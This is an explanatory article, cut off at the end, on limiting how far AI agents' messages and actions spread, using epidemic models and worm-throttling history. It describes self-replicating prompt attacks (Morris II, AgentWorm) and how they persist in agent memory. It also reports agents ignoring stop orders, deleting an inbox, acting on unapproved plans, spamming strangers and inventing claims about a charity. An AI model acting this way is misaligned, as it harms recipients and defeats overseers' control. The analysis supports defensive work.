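# Limits on how far AI agents can spread messages and actions: rate limits, recipient caps and human confirmation

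## How one agent's action reaches many recipients

Propagation limits are rules that cap how far or how fast an AI agent's actions and messages can spread. Agents now send email, post in group chats, hand work to other agents and edit files that other agents read, so a single mistake can reach hundreds of people or machines before anyone notices. An instruction that an outsider plants in an agent's inbox can spread the same way. The four main types of limit are rate limits, recipient caps, hop limits and confirmation gates. Versions of these slowed computer worms and chain messages before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence on how well they work still comes from those earlier uses.

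### Agents, harnesses and the channels between them

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that chooses its own steps and tools to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats this until the task is complete or it needs a person.

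The model at the centre of an agent only produces output such as text, and other software, called the harness, turns that output into actions. In the AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage, a group of agents pursue goals together on the open internet. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the model receives a prompt with its situation, its memory and recent events, and replies in a fixed format that names a tool, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing text or posting to the group chat. The Village's server then carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it into the next prompt. Propagation limits in the harness apply between the model's reply and the action, when software could refuse, wait or ask a person.

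*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a technology report from the United Nations University, divides the harness into eight layers, one of which determines when a proposed action may become an external one. Definitions of "harness" vary, and Anthropic's includes the model's written instructions. For limiting spread, those instructions must be distinguished from software controls, because software can block a tool call, whereas an instruction only makes the model less likely to issue it.

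Agents form an agent-to-agent network when the outputs of some become inputs to others. This can happen without anyone planning it, as when one person's assistant answers an email from a stranger's assistant. The channels differ mainly in how many readers they have. A direct message reaches one reader, while an email reaches everyone it is addressed to, and a single address can be a mailing list with many subscribers. A post in a group channel reaches every member, including agents that the sender did not address. An agent can also delegate a task by splitting it into parts and handing them to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work in parallel.

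Recipients are hardest to count when an agent writes to a shared file, because they read it later and the writer may never learn who they were. Zha and Wang (2026) studied agents that keep memory files and task lists on disk and reload them on a schedule, so text written in one session can influence the next (*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*). In their tests on three open-source agent frameworks, planted text spread over three hops between agents on different frameworks, with no human action after the first message.

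### One-step spread

In one-step spread, the first agent reaches every target itself, and no recipient passes anything on. Examples include a mass email and a bulk deletion, where the targets are files or messages instead of people. Fan-out is the number of recipients or targets that one action reaches. One-step spread happens fastest when fan-out is high, but a long run of small actions can also reach many targets, as happened in the AI Village in December 2025.

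On December 22 the operators told ten agents to spend the week doing as many acts of kindness as possible and to get confirmation from each recipient. The agents chose to send unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the Village's own record, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. The tally of "verified acts" was 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 a day later. These counts are approximate because a Claude model wrote the account, which carries a warning about possible errors. Complaints followed, including one from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, whose entire reply was "Stop."

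The programmer Simon Willison used the logs to find out how one of these emails had reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language. His timeline in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) shows an agent clicking through Gmail's ordinary web page, taking four short sessions to address, write and send the message. That morning it emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, van Rossum at 10:28 and Pike at 10:43. Each of those actions had a fan-out of one, so a filter for mass mailings would not have caught them. The harm came from several agents with the same goal repeating such actions over several days.

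An earlier incident had already shown this risk. Willison quotes a Village post about two weeks in which four Claude agents sent around 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most of them with factual errors. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so fewer people received the emails.

In early 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to his iMessage account. By Boyd's account in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Unlike the Village agents, which wrote once to many strangers, it messaged the same two people hundreds of times, so a limit that counts only new recipients would have let nearly all of those 500 messages through.

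### Chain spread

In chain spread, each recipient can become a sender. The first agent may contact only two or three others, and the total number reached then depends on what those recipients do.

Security researchers first studied this as an attack. A self-replicating prompt is text that leads an agent reading it to pass the same text on to others. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one built in a laboratory and named Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It spread between email assistants that look up old messages when they draft new ones, so a stored copy could end up in outgoing mail. A revised version of the paper (Cohen, 2025) reported that each affected assistant compromised 20 more within one to three days. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed the same kind of spread among agents that talk in pairs. In a simulated town of ten agents,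 text planted in one had reached all of them by turn 4.7, and in a town of twenty by turn 6.3.

Doubling the number of agents in the town added fewer than two turns to the infection's spread, as expected when each newly infected agent also infects others. The spread depended on the planted text gaining special priority in the agents' memories. When Lee and Tiwari ran a variant without that priority, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. Both 2024 studies used models that are now old, so the rates they measured are a poor guide to current models, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's age.

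A false claim can also spread without an attacker. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes how its agents built a web tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and wrote into memory that all later outreach should mention the reply. By the end of the campaign, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90 percent.

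Kozobarich traces such errors to the way agents keep memory. When an agent's notes grow too long, it condenses them and tends to keep a conclusion but omit the doubt attached to it. Another agent then reads the conclusion as settled and builds on it. On another occasion, the Village agents spent a day looking for a document that one of them had hallucinated, and when the human operators told them it did not exist, they treated this as gaslighting.

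The software-security non-profit OWASP (2025) lists cascading failures among the ten main risks of agents, separately from insecure messages between agents. SC Media describes a cascading failure as an initial defect that spreads across connected agents until it affects the whole system. Such failures are a large part of the case for propagation limits. A filter for malicious text would have missed the Heifer emails, which were sincere but wrong, whereas a limit on the number of messages or recipients works the same way whatever the text contains.

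### Four limits on one email agent

Suppose a company's agent handles customer email and has the addresses of 2,000 customers it has never written to. It drafts a notice with the wrong price and tries to send it to all of them. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Limit | What it restricts | Rule for this agent | Effect on the wrong notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient cap | The fan-out of a single action | At most 10 addresses per message | The mailing takes 200 messages |
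| Rate limit | Actions, messages or new recipients per unit of time | At most 20 new recipients a day | 20 customers get it on the first day; all 2,000 would take 100 days |
| Hop limit | How many times a message or task may be passed on | At most two forwards by agents | No effect on the first mailing; customers' own agents cannot relay it past the second forward |
| Confirmation gate | Whether an action goes ahead without a person | A person approves any message to more than five outside addresses | The notice waits until someone has looked at it |

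A recipient cap does little on its own, however strict it looks, because software can send 200 messages in minutes. It becomes useful when combined with a rate limit, or with human confirmation when the agent asks for an exception. A hop limit matters only when messages or actions spread from agent to agent.

A cap on recipients per email would not have stopped the Village's thank-you notes, because each email went to only one address. A per-minute rate limit would not have stopped them either, because only one email went out every 15 minutes. A daily limit on new recipients would have cut the campaign short. A confirmation step might have done so too, if the person confirming had read the emails and seen them as the recipients did.

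### Where a limit can sit

The harness is the natural place to apply all four limits because it handles each tool call before the call takes effect. Anthropic's apps let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked, so an agent may read a calendar freely but must wait for approval before it sends an invitation. Liu cites the coding agent Claude Code, which applies a hop limit to tasks by capping the depth of delegation at five.

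However, a harness can only count actions it can identify. The Village agents sent their email through a browser, so the harness received only mouse clicks and keystrokes, including the click on "Send", and a rule attached to a dedicated email tool would not have been triggered.

A messaging service such as a mail provider, by contrast, can cap recipients and count sends for each account, however the agent produced the messages. But it has little information about the agent's task or whether a person has approved a message. Its counts are also per account, so an agent that opens an account with another provider starts again from zero.

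A mail filter or the recipient's own harness can reject or hold messages from unknown senders. This protects whoever installs it, even if the sender has no limits. Hop limits depend on the receiving agent's software, which has to respect a count of earlier forwards carried with the message. In the one test of labels that travel with messages, Lee and Tiwari marked text written by agents so that receiving agents could tell it from a user's request. The marker alone did not stop the infection, but it worked well when combined with other defences.

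### Why an instruction to the model is not a limit

The remaining option is to put a rule in the model's instructions, where many operators start. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence group, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, she described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, but adds that Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop.

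Her explanation appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary to fit the model's working space, and the summary left out her instruction. The instruction had existed only as a sentence in the model's input, so once it was gone, nothing else prevented the model from deleting emails in the inbox where she had the most to lose.

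Instructions can fail for reasons other than compaction. Liu describes agents that acknowledge "stop" but keep acting, and agents that write a plan for approval and then carry it out unapproved. Planted text can also compete with the operator's rules, because both enter the same input. Liu calculates that if each step independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, a run of 100 steps has about a 37 percent chance of containing no failure. By the same arithmetic, an instruction that a model follows 99 percent of the time will probably fail at least once in 100 occasions. A harness that allows 20 new recipients a day enforces that cap even when the model fails to follow its instructions, on every route the harness covers.

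Instructions are still useful. After the complaints, the Village's operators told the agents to send no more unsolicited email, and the agents changed course immediately. Willison first thought this was a poor remedy compared with disabling the email accounts. He changed his mind because an agent with a whole computer could open a browser and register a free webmail account, and only an instruction in the prompt would cover that.

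The Village has since added an approval tool. The agents must submit the recipient and text of any outreach, and a person approves it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. As Binksmith describes it, though, the operators tell the agents to use the tool and, after a refusal, prompt them not to go ahead, so an agent can still send a message without approval. The tool would be a confirmation gate only if the harness or the mail service held each message until a person approved it.

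## How many contacts an outbreak needs

A limit can stop chain spread without blocking every bad message if it keeps each affected agent from affecting more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call that average the reproduction number, R. It depends on how many recipients an affected agent reaches and how readily they take up what it sends. Rate limits and recipient caps limit the number of recipients.

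### The reproduction number

Suppose an agent picks up a false claim or a planted instruction and starts passing it on. The contact rate is the number of new recipients it reaches per hour. The removal rate is the share of affected agents that stop spreading per hour because a person shuts them down, software resets their memory or they correct themselves. If the removal rate is one eighth per hour, an affected agent stays active for eight hours on average. Dividing the contact rate by the removal rate therefore gives an agent's lifetime contacts, d, the average number of recipients it reaches before it stops.

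Some recipients ignore what they receive. The adoption probability, q, is the chance that a recipient takes it up and passes it on. Multiplying the two gives the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects:

R = d × q, where d = contact rate ÷ removal rate

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a population of identical agents. In its model, the content of an agent's session spreads but the agents' weights don't change, so a reset clears an agent but doesn't prevent reinfection. The idea of a threshold is much older than AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) credits Kephart and White with showing that a computer virus persists only if it spreads fast enough relative to the rate at which people clean infected machines.

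When R is below 1, each generation of affected agents is smaller than the last on average. The first agent affects R others, those affect R² in total, and so on. The expected size of the outbreak, including the first agent, is therefore 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − R). An R of 0.5 gives two affected agents, 0.8 gives five and 0.95 gives twenty. The size climbs steeply as R nears 1, so a limit needs some margin. If an operator lowers R to 0.95 assuming that q is 0.05, but q is really 0.06, then R is 1.14 and the formula no longer applies.

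The formula gives the size of an outbreak once it has started. Wu and colleagues stress that a model which goes wrong less often produces fewer first cases, and so fewer outbreaks, without lowering R. A large population of agents, each making many decisions a day, will still produce some first cases. Ten unrelated mistakes at an R of 0.8 would affect about 50 agents in all.

### A worked example

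Suppose each affected agent contacts ten new recipients an hour, its operators take eight hours on average to find and stop it, and 5 percent of recipients adopt what they receive. Then d is 80 and R is 4. A rate limit of two new recipients an hour cuts d to 16 and R to 0.8, so the expected total is five affected agents. The table gives results for other delays and adoption probabilities.

| New recipients an hour | Hours until removal | q | d | R | Expected outbreak |
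|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | Can keep growing |
| 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.8 | About 5 agents |
| 2 | 60 | 0.05 | 120 | 6 | Can keep growing |
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 16 | 11 | Can keep growing |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 | About 3 agents |

The value 0.69 comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of personal assistants whose users exchange files. When an assistant read a file that carried the planted text, it adopted the text's goal in 69 percent of cases with the most resistant of four models and in every case with the least resistant. These figures count adoption whether or not the assistant passed anything on, so q may be lower. If q is 0.69, d must stay below 1 ÷ 0.69, or 1.45, to keep R below 1. An agent that reaches two recipients before it stops has an R of 1.38.

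A recipient cap does not bound d by itself, because lifetime contacts are the number of new recipients per message multiplied by the number of messages, and the cap limits only the number per message. With a cap of ten and a q of 0.05, two messages to ten new recipients each bring R to 1, and a third raises it above 1. If q is 0.69, a single message to ten recipients gives an R of 6.9.

A rate limit has the same gap, since it bounds contacts per hour but not the number of hours. At two new recipients an hour and a q of 0.05, R reaches 1 once the average affected agent has been active for ten hours. If agents go wrong on a Friday evening and nobody stops them until Monday morning, 60 hours later, R is 6. That is worse than in the first row of the table, where there is no rate limit but each agent is stopped after eight hours. The limit does give people more time to act before R reaches 1.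 They have ten hours instead of two when q is 0.05, but only about 43 minutes when q is 0.69. A fixed allowance of new recipients that only a person can renew would bound d directly, because it runs out even if nobody notices the fault.

Operators cannot count on affected agents to stop spreading a message on their own. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents that reuse one another's output, and fitted a similar epidemic model to the results. In the best-fitting version, an agent had a 37 to 92 percent chance per round of adopting the claim from an affected neighbour, depending on how the team was connected, and agents dropped the claim at a rate of zero to 2.5 percent per round. By the end, 82 to 100 percent of agents had adopted it. With self-correction that weak, a person or software outside the language model has to remove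 affected agents.

### Why R above 1 does not guarantee a large outbreak

R is an average, and an outbreak that begins with one agent can die out by luck. The first agent might happen to contact only recipients that ignore it, or the few that adopt the message might pass it to nobody else. Wang and Saxena calculate the odds with a branching process, a model in which every affected agent affects a random number of others independently of the rest. Write x for the chance that an outbreak started by one agent eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of its d contacts must come to nothing, either because the recipient does not adopt the message, with probability 1 − q, or because it does and its own branch dies out, with probability q × x. So x is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

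x = (1 − q + qx)^d

When R is 1 or less, that solution is 1 and the outbreak always ends. When R is above 1, there is some chance that the outbreak continues for as long as unaffected agents remain.

Wang and Saxena set q to the rates at which planted text succeeded against particular models in published tests. They treat these rates as upper bounds, since a recipient must also pass the text on. The most resistant model in one benchmark was Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, at 10.7 percent. If each of its messages had ten readers, R would be 1.07 and one affected agent would have a 14 percent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With twenty readers, R would be 2.14 and the chance 85 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6 percent, five readers would give a 67 percent chance. Whether R crosses the threshold depends only on q multiplied by the number of readers, so a model that is ten times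 harder to fool has the same R if its messages reach ten times as many readers.

The chance of an outbreak also depends on how evenly the spreading is divided among agents. In the example with an R of 4, the chance is 98 percent if every affected agent makes exactly 80 contacts. If operators instead remove agents at random times, catching some within minutes and missing others for a day or more, the chance drops to 75 percent even though R is still 4. Real spread may well be uneven. In the large simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on, yet 53 percent of infected agents infected no one.

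Luck has a similar effect below the threshold. With 16 contacts and a q of 0.05, the first agent affects nobody 44 percent of the time. The average outbreak of five agents combines these one-agent cases with the rest, which average about eight. An operator who has seen several incidents end after one agent therefore has little evidence that the next will too.

### Agents with unequal contacts

So far every agent has had the same d and q. When agents differ, epidemiologists replace the single number with a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents of kind i that one affected agent of kind j affects, calculated as before by multiplying lifetime contacts by adoption probability. R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, the factor by which the outbreak grows per generation once the mix of kinds among affected agents has settled.

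Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with invented values. Networked agents can write to shared channels, while more isolated agents read some of what the networked ones produce. Each affected networked agent affects, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each affected isolated agent affects 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. An operator who checked each kind separately would find 0.75 and 0.45, both below 1, and might conclude that neither could sustain an outbreak.

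Together, the two groups can sustain an outbreak. Each isolated agent that catches the problem leads to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, affected isolated agents, including itself, and these can pass it back to networked agents. This route adds 0.40 × 1.8 × 0.55, or about 0.40, to the 0.75 networked agents that each networked agent affects directly, for a total of 1.15. Counted generation by generation, R is 1.092. In Matsuoka's example, isolating messages, quarantining imported files and removing affected agents faster reduce R to 0.381. None of the four entries has to be zero for this, but a limit that covers only traffic within each group would not stop the groups from passing the problem back and forth.

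Averages mislead even more when a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. In a group of 1,000 agents, for example, 990 might each send to four others and receive from four, while ten hubs each send to 200 and receive from 200. The average agent has about six contacts, so R appears to be 0.3 when q is 0.05. But a third of all messages go to the hubs, and each hub that adopts a message sends it to 200 recipients. If contacts are otherwise random, the average recipient of a message has about 70 contacts, and R is 3.5.

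In scale-free networks this effect has no upper bound. The share of members with k contacts falls in proportion to a fixed power of k, so most members have few contacts and a handful, the hubs, have very many. When the exponent is between 2 and 3, the variance in contacts keeps rising as the network grows. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani showed in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that such networks have no epidemic threshold, so an infection can persist however weakly it spreads. *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* concludes that measures that only slow a virus cannot eradicate it in these networks, and argues for curing the hubs instead.

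Strictly, the result holds only for infinite networks. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, explains that a real network has a finite effective threshold because its best-connected member has a limited number of contacts. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that clustering, where an agent's contacts also contact one another, helps to protect a network when it is combined with correlations between members' numbers of contacts. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that if members can catch the infection more than once, the threshold vanishes in any large network whose best-connected member gains contacts as the network grows, whereas if removal is permanent, it vanishes only in scale-free networks. An agent that is reset without fixing what made it susceptible can be infected again, so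 the first, less favourable case applies to it.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes close to this pattern. *MoltGraph* (2026) recorded 11,874 agents there over 30 days and estimated power-law exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, but the fit was too poor to call the network scale-free. A few agents still had far more connections than the rest. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that removing Moltbook's most connected agents quickly broke the network into pieces, while removing agents at random had little effect.

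All this favours a hard ceiling on each agent's lifetime contacts over a target for the average. With a ceiling, R cannot exceed the maximum number of contacts times the highest q, however the network is arranged. In the example with ten hubs, a ceiling of 20 recipients per agent would cut R from 3.5 to about 0.5 without affecting the other 990 agents. A ceiling also removes the extreme numbers of contacts that produce the scale-free result, whereas a lower adoption probability does not.

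### How readily agents adopt unsafe work

The calculations depend heavily on q, and few studies have measured anything close to it. Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent continues harmful work it inherits. They built 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, refunds and medical privacy, and ran each under three conditions. The agent received a legitimate task in the first condition and a direct harmful request in the second. In the third, the exposure condition, it was told to continue a task and given the task's history, in which another model had pursued the same harmful request and was about to act on it. A protected log recorded harm only if the agent under test carried out the prohibited action itself.

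| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The harm rate was 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks and 40 to 95 percent after exposure. A model can therefore look safe in ordinary testing and still be likely to pass harm on once exposed. The last two columns also show that GLM-5.3 refused or failed to complete most harmful requests made to it directly, but carried out more than half of them when they arrived as work in progress.

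The history the agent inherited made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues cut it off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, harm fell to between 5 and 20 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But none of those DeepSeek runs completed the task safely, because they all timed out or stopped without resolving it.

These percentages are not values of q, because the test covered a single handoff and did not check whether the agent would pass the harmful plan on. A model altered to refuse less wrote the histories, and the agents received them as their own earlier work, which may be more persuasive than a message from a stranger. Each scenario ran once per condition, so each accounts for five percentage points, and zero harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 14 percent. Wu and colleagues did not observe a chain of agents or test any limits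 on such a chain. Their epidemic model cannot predict anything without contact and removal rates from a real deployment.

### AgentWorm and its projection

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured something closer to q. They tested a self-replicating prompt on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network, using five models, three delivery routes and three harmful payloads. They ran 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the planted text stayed in the agent's configuration, took effect after a restart and appeared in the agent's later replies, where other agents could read it. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded, ranging from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. In the 90 trials that included five restarts, the text survived every restart and no infected agent corrected itself.

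In each trial, the worm could make up to three attempts on the same agent. The repeat attempts raised its success rate from 22 to 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 and from 54 to 78 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Repeated messages to one recipient therefore increase q without changing d, and a rate limit that counts only new recipients does not restrict them.

Written warnings to the agents lowered AgentWorm's success rate, but did not stop it. The strongest set that Zhang and colleagues tried told agents not to alter their own configuration on outside instructions, and it reduced the rate only from 65 to 37 percent across four models. Warnings may work better against other content, since a simple one made agents mostly immune to the self-spreading ideas in *Mind Viruses* (2026). The control that stopped AgentWorm completely was a sandbox, which discards an agent's changes to its files when the session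 ends. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox switched on.

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project the worm's spread through 40,000 agents, each contacting five others per cycle. They assumed that operators clean a fixed share of infected agents every cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected. If operators clean 5 percent per cycle, infection levels off at 95 to 97 percent of agents, depending on the model. If they clean 50 percent, it still levels off at 37 to 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot contain the worm.

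In their results, at the average success rate, the worm dies out with one contact per cycle and 50 percent removal. With one contact per cycle and only 5 percent removal, their formula still gives about 90 percent infected. Cutting agents' contacts to a fifth of the former number achieves little unless someone also removes infected agents quickly.

The case in which the worm dies out is close to the threshold, and the result depends on whether cleaning or contact comes first. The formula in effect applies each cycle's cleaning to newly infected agents before they have contacted anyone. If each agent instead made its contact first, it would be active for two cycles on average, so d would be 2, R would be 2 × 0.63, or 1.26, and the worm could survive. The results for five contacts are much further from the threshold and stay on the same side of it in either order.

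Zhang and colleagues assume in their projection that every agent has the same number of contacts and that each contact is as likely to succeed as a full laboratory trial, which included repeated attempts. They expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice odd requests. They also chose the contact and removal rates themselves. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested a harness that enforced a rate limit or a recipient cap, so the projection shows how low such a limit would have to be, but not whether it would be effective against a spreading worm.

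## Rate limits: slowing an agent that contacts too many new recipients

In 2003 two engineers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol released a live computer worm among machines fitted with a rate limiter and timed its spread. The timings are a poor guide to agents, because worms connect to machines whereas agents write to people and other agents. The design is still a good starting point, and at least one company that provides email accounts for agents now uses a similar limit and queues messages that exceed it.

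### The virus throttle

Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes new connections more slowly and mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting only new contacts should therefore slow a worm and leave most normal traffic untouched.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the limiter as follows:

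1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines contacted recently. Connections to any of them go through at once, without limit.
2. If the list has fewer than five entries, a new machine joins it and the connection also goes through at once.
3. If the list is full, a connection to a new machine joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others waiting for the same machine. That machine joins the list and the oldest entry drops out.
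5. If nothing is waiting and the list is full, the oldest entry drops out anyway, which leaves room for one new machine.
6. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks every further connection attempt.

A web page that loads content from ten new machines would finish loading about nine seconds late, while a worm that tries to contact 100 new machines a second would fill the queue in about one second.

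The throttle delays connections instead of dropping them because some of the connections it limits will be legitimate. Ordinary software sometimes contacts several new machines at once, and its traffic then resembles a worm's. If the throttle dropped those connections, the user would lose a page or an email. A delay only makes the user wait a few seconds, so the limit can be much stricter.

The queue of delayed connections also serves as an alarm. It grows only while a machine attempts new contacts faster than one a second, so the backlog from a short burst clears, while a worm's keeps growing. Twycross and Williamson observed a range of normal users and found that the queue rarely held more than a handful of connections. They treated a queue of 100 as near-certain evidence of a fault, whatever program had caused it.

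### What the 2003 tests found

The first test measured how long an infected machine ran before the queue filled. Twycross and Williamson used two real worms, Nimda and Slammer, and a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until full stop | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
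| Nimda | 120 to 200 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The paper gives both figures for Nimda's speed. At the lower speeds, the results match simple arithmetic. If a worm makes 20 attempts a second and the limiter releases one, the queue grows by 19 a second and fills in 5.3 seconds. Nimda filled the queue sooner than its average speed implies, perhaps because it makes attempts in bursts. The slowest worm in the test made 20 attempts a second. A worm that made one attempt a second would never build a queue and could try 86,400 machines a day.

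For the second test, they put Nimda on one of 16 vulnerable Windows machines and varied how many of the 16 had the throttle. They ran each arrangement ten times and averaged the results.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | Baseline |
| 25% | All 16 infected, slightly sooner | About a quarter lower |
| 50% | All 16 infected, slightly sooner | More than half lower |
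| 75% | About half infected after 20 minutes, and still not all after 70 | About a tenth of the baseline |
| 100% | No spread | Fell quickly to zero |

There was less evidence on how much the throttle inconvenienced users. Several researchers ran it on their own machines and reported no trouble, and a larger trial on a shared gateway had only begun. Twycross and Williamson also replayed recorded traffic from HP's network through a simulator. Most of it passed without delay, and the simulator did not wrongly flag any of it as a worm. They gave no figures for the number of users or the length of the delays.

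The worm also could not tamper with the throttle, because it infected a virtual Windows machine while the throttle ran in the Linux system hosting that machine. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may be able to edit a counter stored there or restart the program that keeps the count, so a limiter for agents needs the same separation.

### Partial coverage

A machine with a throttle is as likely to catch a worm as one without. The throttle only keeps the machine from passing the worm on, so the benefit goes to other machines and owners have little reason of their own to install it. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, calculated how fast a worm spreads when only some machines have a throttle. If half of them do, the worm spreads half as fast, and at 90 percent coverage it still spreads a tenth as fast.

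HP's small test was even less favourable: protecting half the machines did not slow the infection at all. The eight unprotected machines each made over 100 attempts a second, which was presumably enough to find the other eight quickly.

In Brumley and colleagues' model, nobody cleans infected machines, so a slower worm still eventually reaches every vulnerable one. Limiting only some agents is more useful when infected ones are cleaned. If limited agents pass nothing on and contacts are random, R (the average number of agents each infected agent infects) falls in proportion to the share of agents with the limit. An R of 4 becomes 2 when half of agents have the limit and drops below 1 when more than three quarters do. With a smaller share, the limit slows the spread but doesn't stop it.

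A company can cover all of its own agents by putting the limit in a mail server or harness that they must use. It also has a motive that the owner of a single machine lacked, because many of the recipients the limit protects are the company's own agents. Across companies, coverage depends on whether each one chooses to apply a limit, unless the messaging service applies one to every account.

### The email and instant-messaging versions

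Williamson adapted the throttle to email in 2003 and tested it with real viruses. The reasoning was the same, since a virus sends messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses. But unlike a network connection, one email can have many recipients.

An HP patent from the same work, *Propagation of viruses through an information technology network* (Williamson, Griffin and Norman, 2008), deals with this by giving each sender a credit. The credit rises by one for every interval in which the sender sends nothing, up to a maximum, and falls by one for each recipient of a message. Suppose a sender with a credit of three writes to eight people. One version of the system sends three copies and holds back the other five. Another holds the whole message until the credit reaches eight. The alarm responds to how fast the queue grows, so one message to 2,000 addresses can trigger it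 immediately.

In 2004, Williamson and Parry analysed a company's instant messaging server with 710 users and concluded that a throttle would slow and stop worms there. According to *On Instant Messaging Worms, Analysis and Countermeasures* (Mannan and van Oorschot, 2005), the analysis covered 39,740 messages from 223 senders over 72 days. With a list of five recent contacts, the throttle would have queued fewer than 10 percent of messages for most users. Williamson and Parry recommended a limit of one new contact a day to contain a worm, although one a minute would have bothered people less.

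A limit of one a day is 86,400 times stricter than one a second. It is probably stricter because Nimda guessed at addresses and mostly missed, whereas a messaging worm takes its targets from a contact list and nearly always reaches someone. Agents are more like messaging worms because they work from real address books and mailboxes, so their limits should be set over hours and days.

In the version that Williamson and Parry preferred, messages leave at once and the queue only keeps a record of them. When the record passes a threshold, the server blocks messages to new contacts and asks the user to confirm the recorded messages. The queue therefore only detects a possible worm, and a few messages always get out before the block. Users with the longest contact lists released the fewest. In SC Media's *IM security*, Williamson explains that this is because a worm has no information about which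 contacts are recent, so the longer the list, the more likely it is to pick someone new. He adds that the throttle cannot stop a worm, only slow it until a more definite remedy is available.

Mannan and van Oorschot doubted that the data were typical. The HP users each sent fewer than 2.5 messages a day, while users of a public chat service they studied sent 334. They also noted that the throttle does not handle group chats, where one message reaches many people, and that a worm might answer the confirmation request itself.

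Another objection matters more for agents than it did for worms. A worm could wait and watch to learn which contacts were on the recent list, then spread to them freely. An affected agent doesn't need to wait, because its recent correspondence is usually in its working memory or its mailbox. If it can write to five exempt contacts without limit, and each adopts what it receives with a probability of 0.69, the high value from the last section, R is already 3.45 before the agent contacts anyone new. Exempting recent recipients from the limit is reasonable against one-step spread, such as a mass mailing to strangers, but stopping chain spread among agents that talk to one another all day requires a limit on familiar contacts too.

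Mannan and van Oorschot proposed throttling only files and messages with links, which most users send rarely. In their data, users sent 1.84 files a day, compared with 334 messages. This avoids slowing ordinary conversation, but it would not help much with agents, since plain text can carry a false claim or a self-replicating prompt.

### What to count

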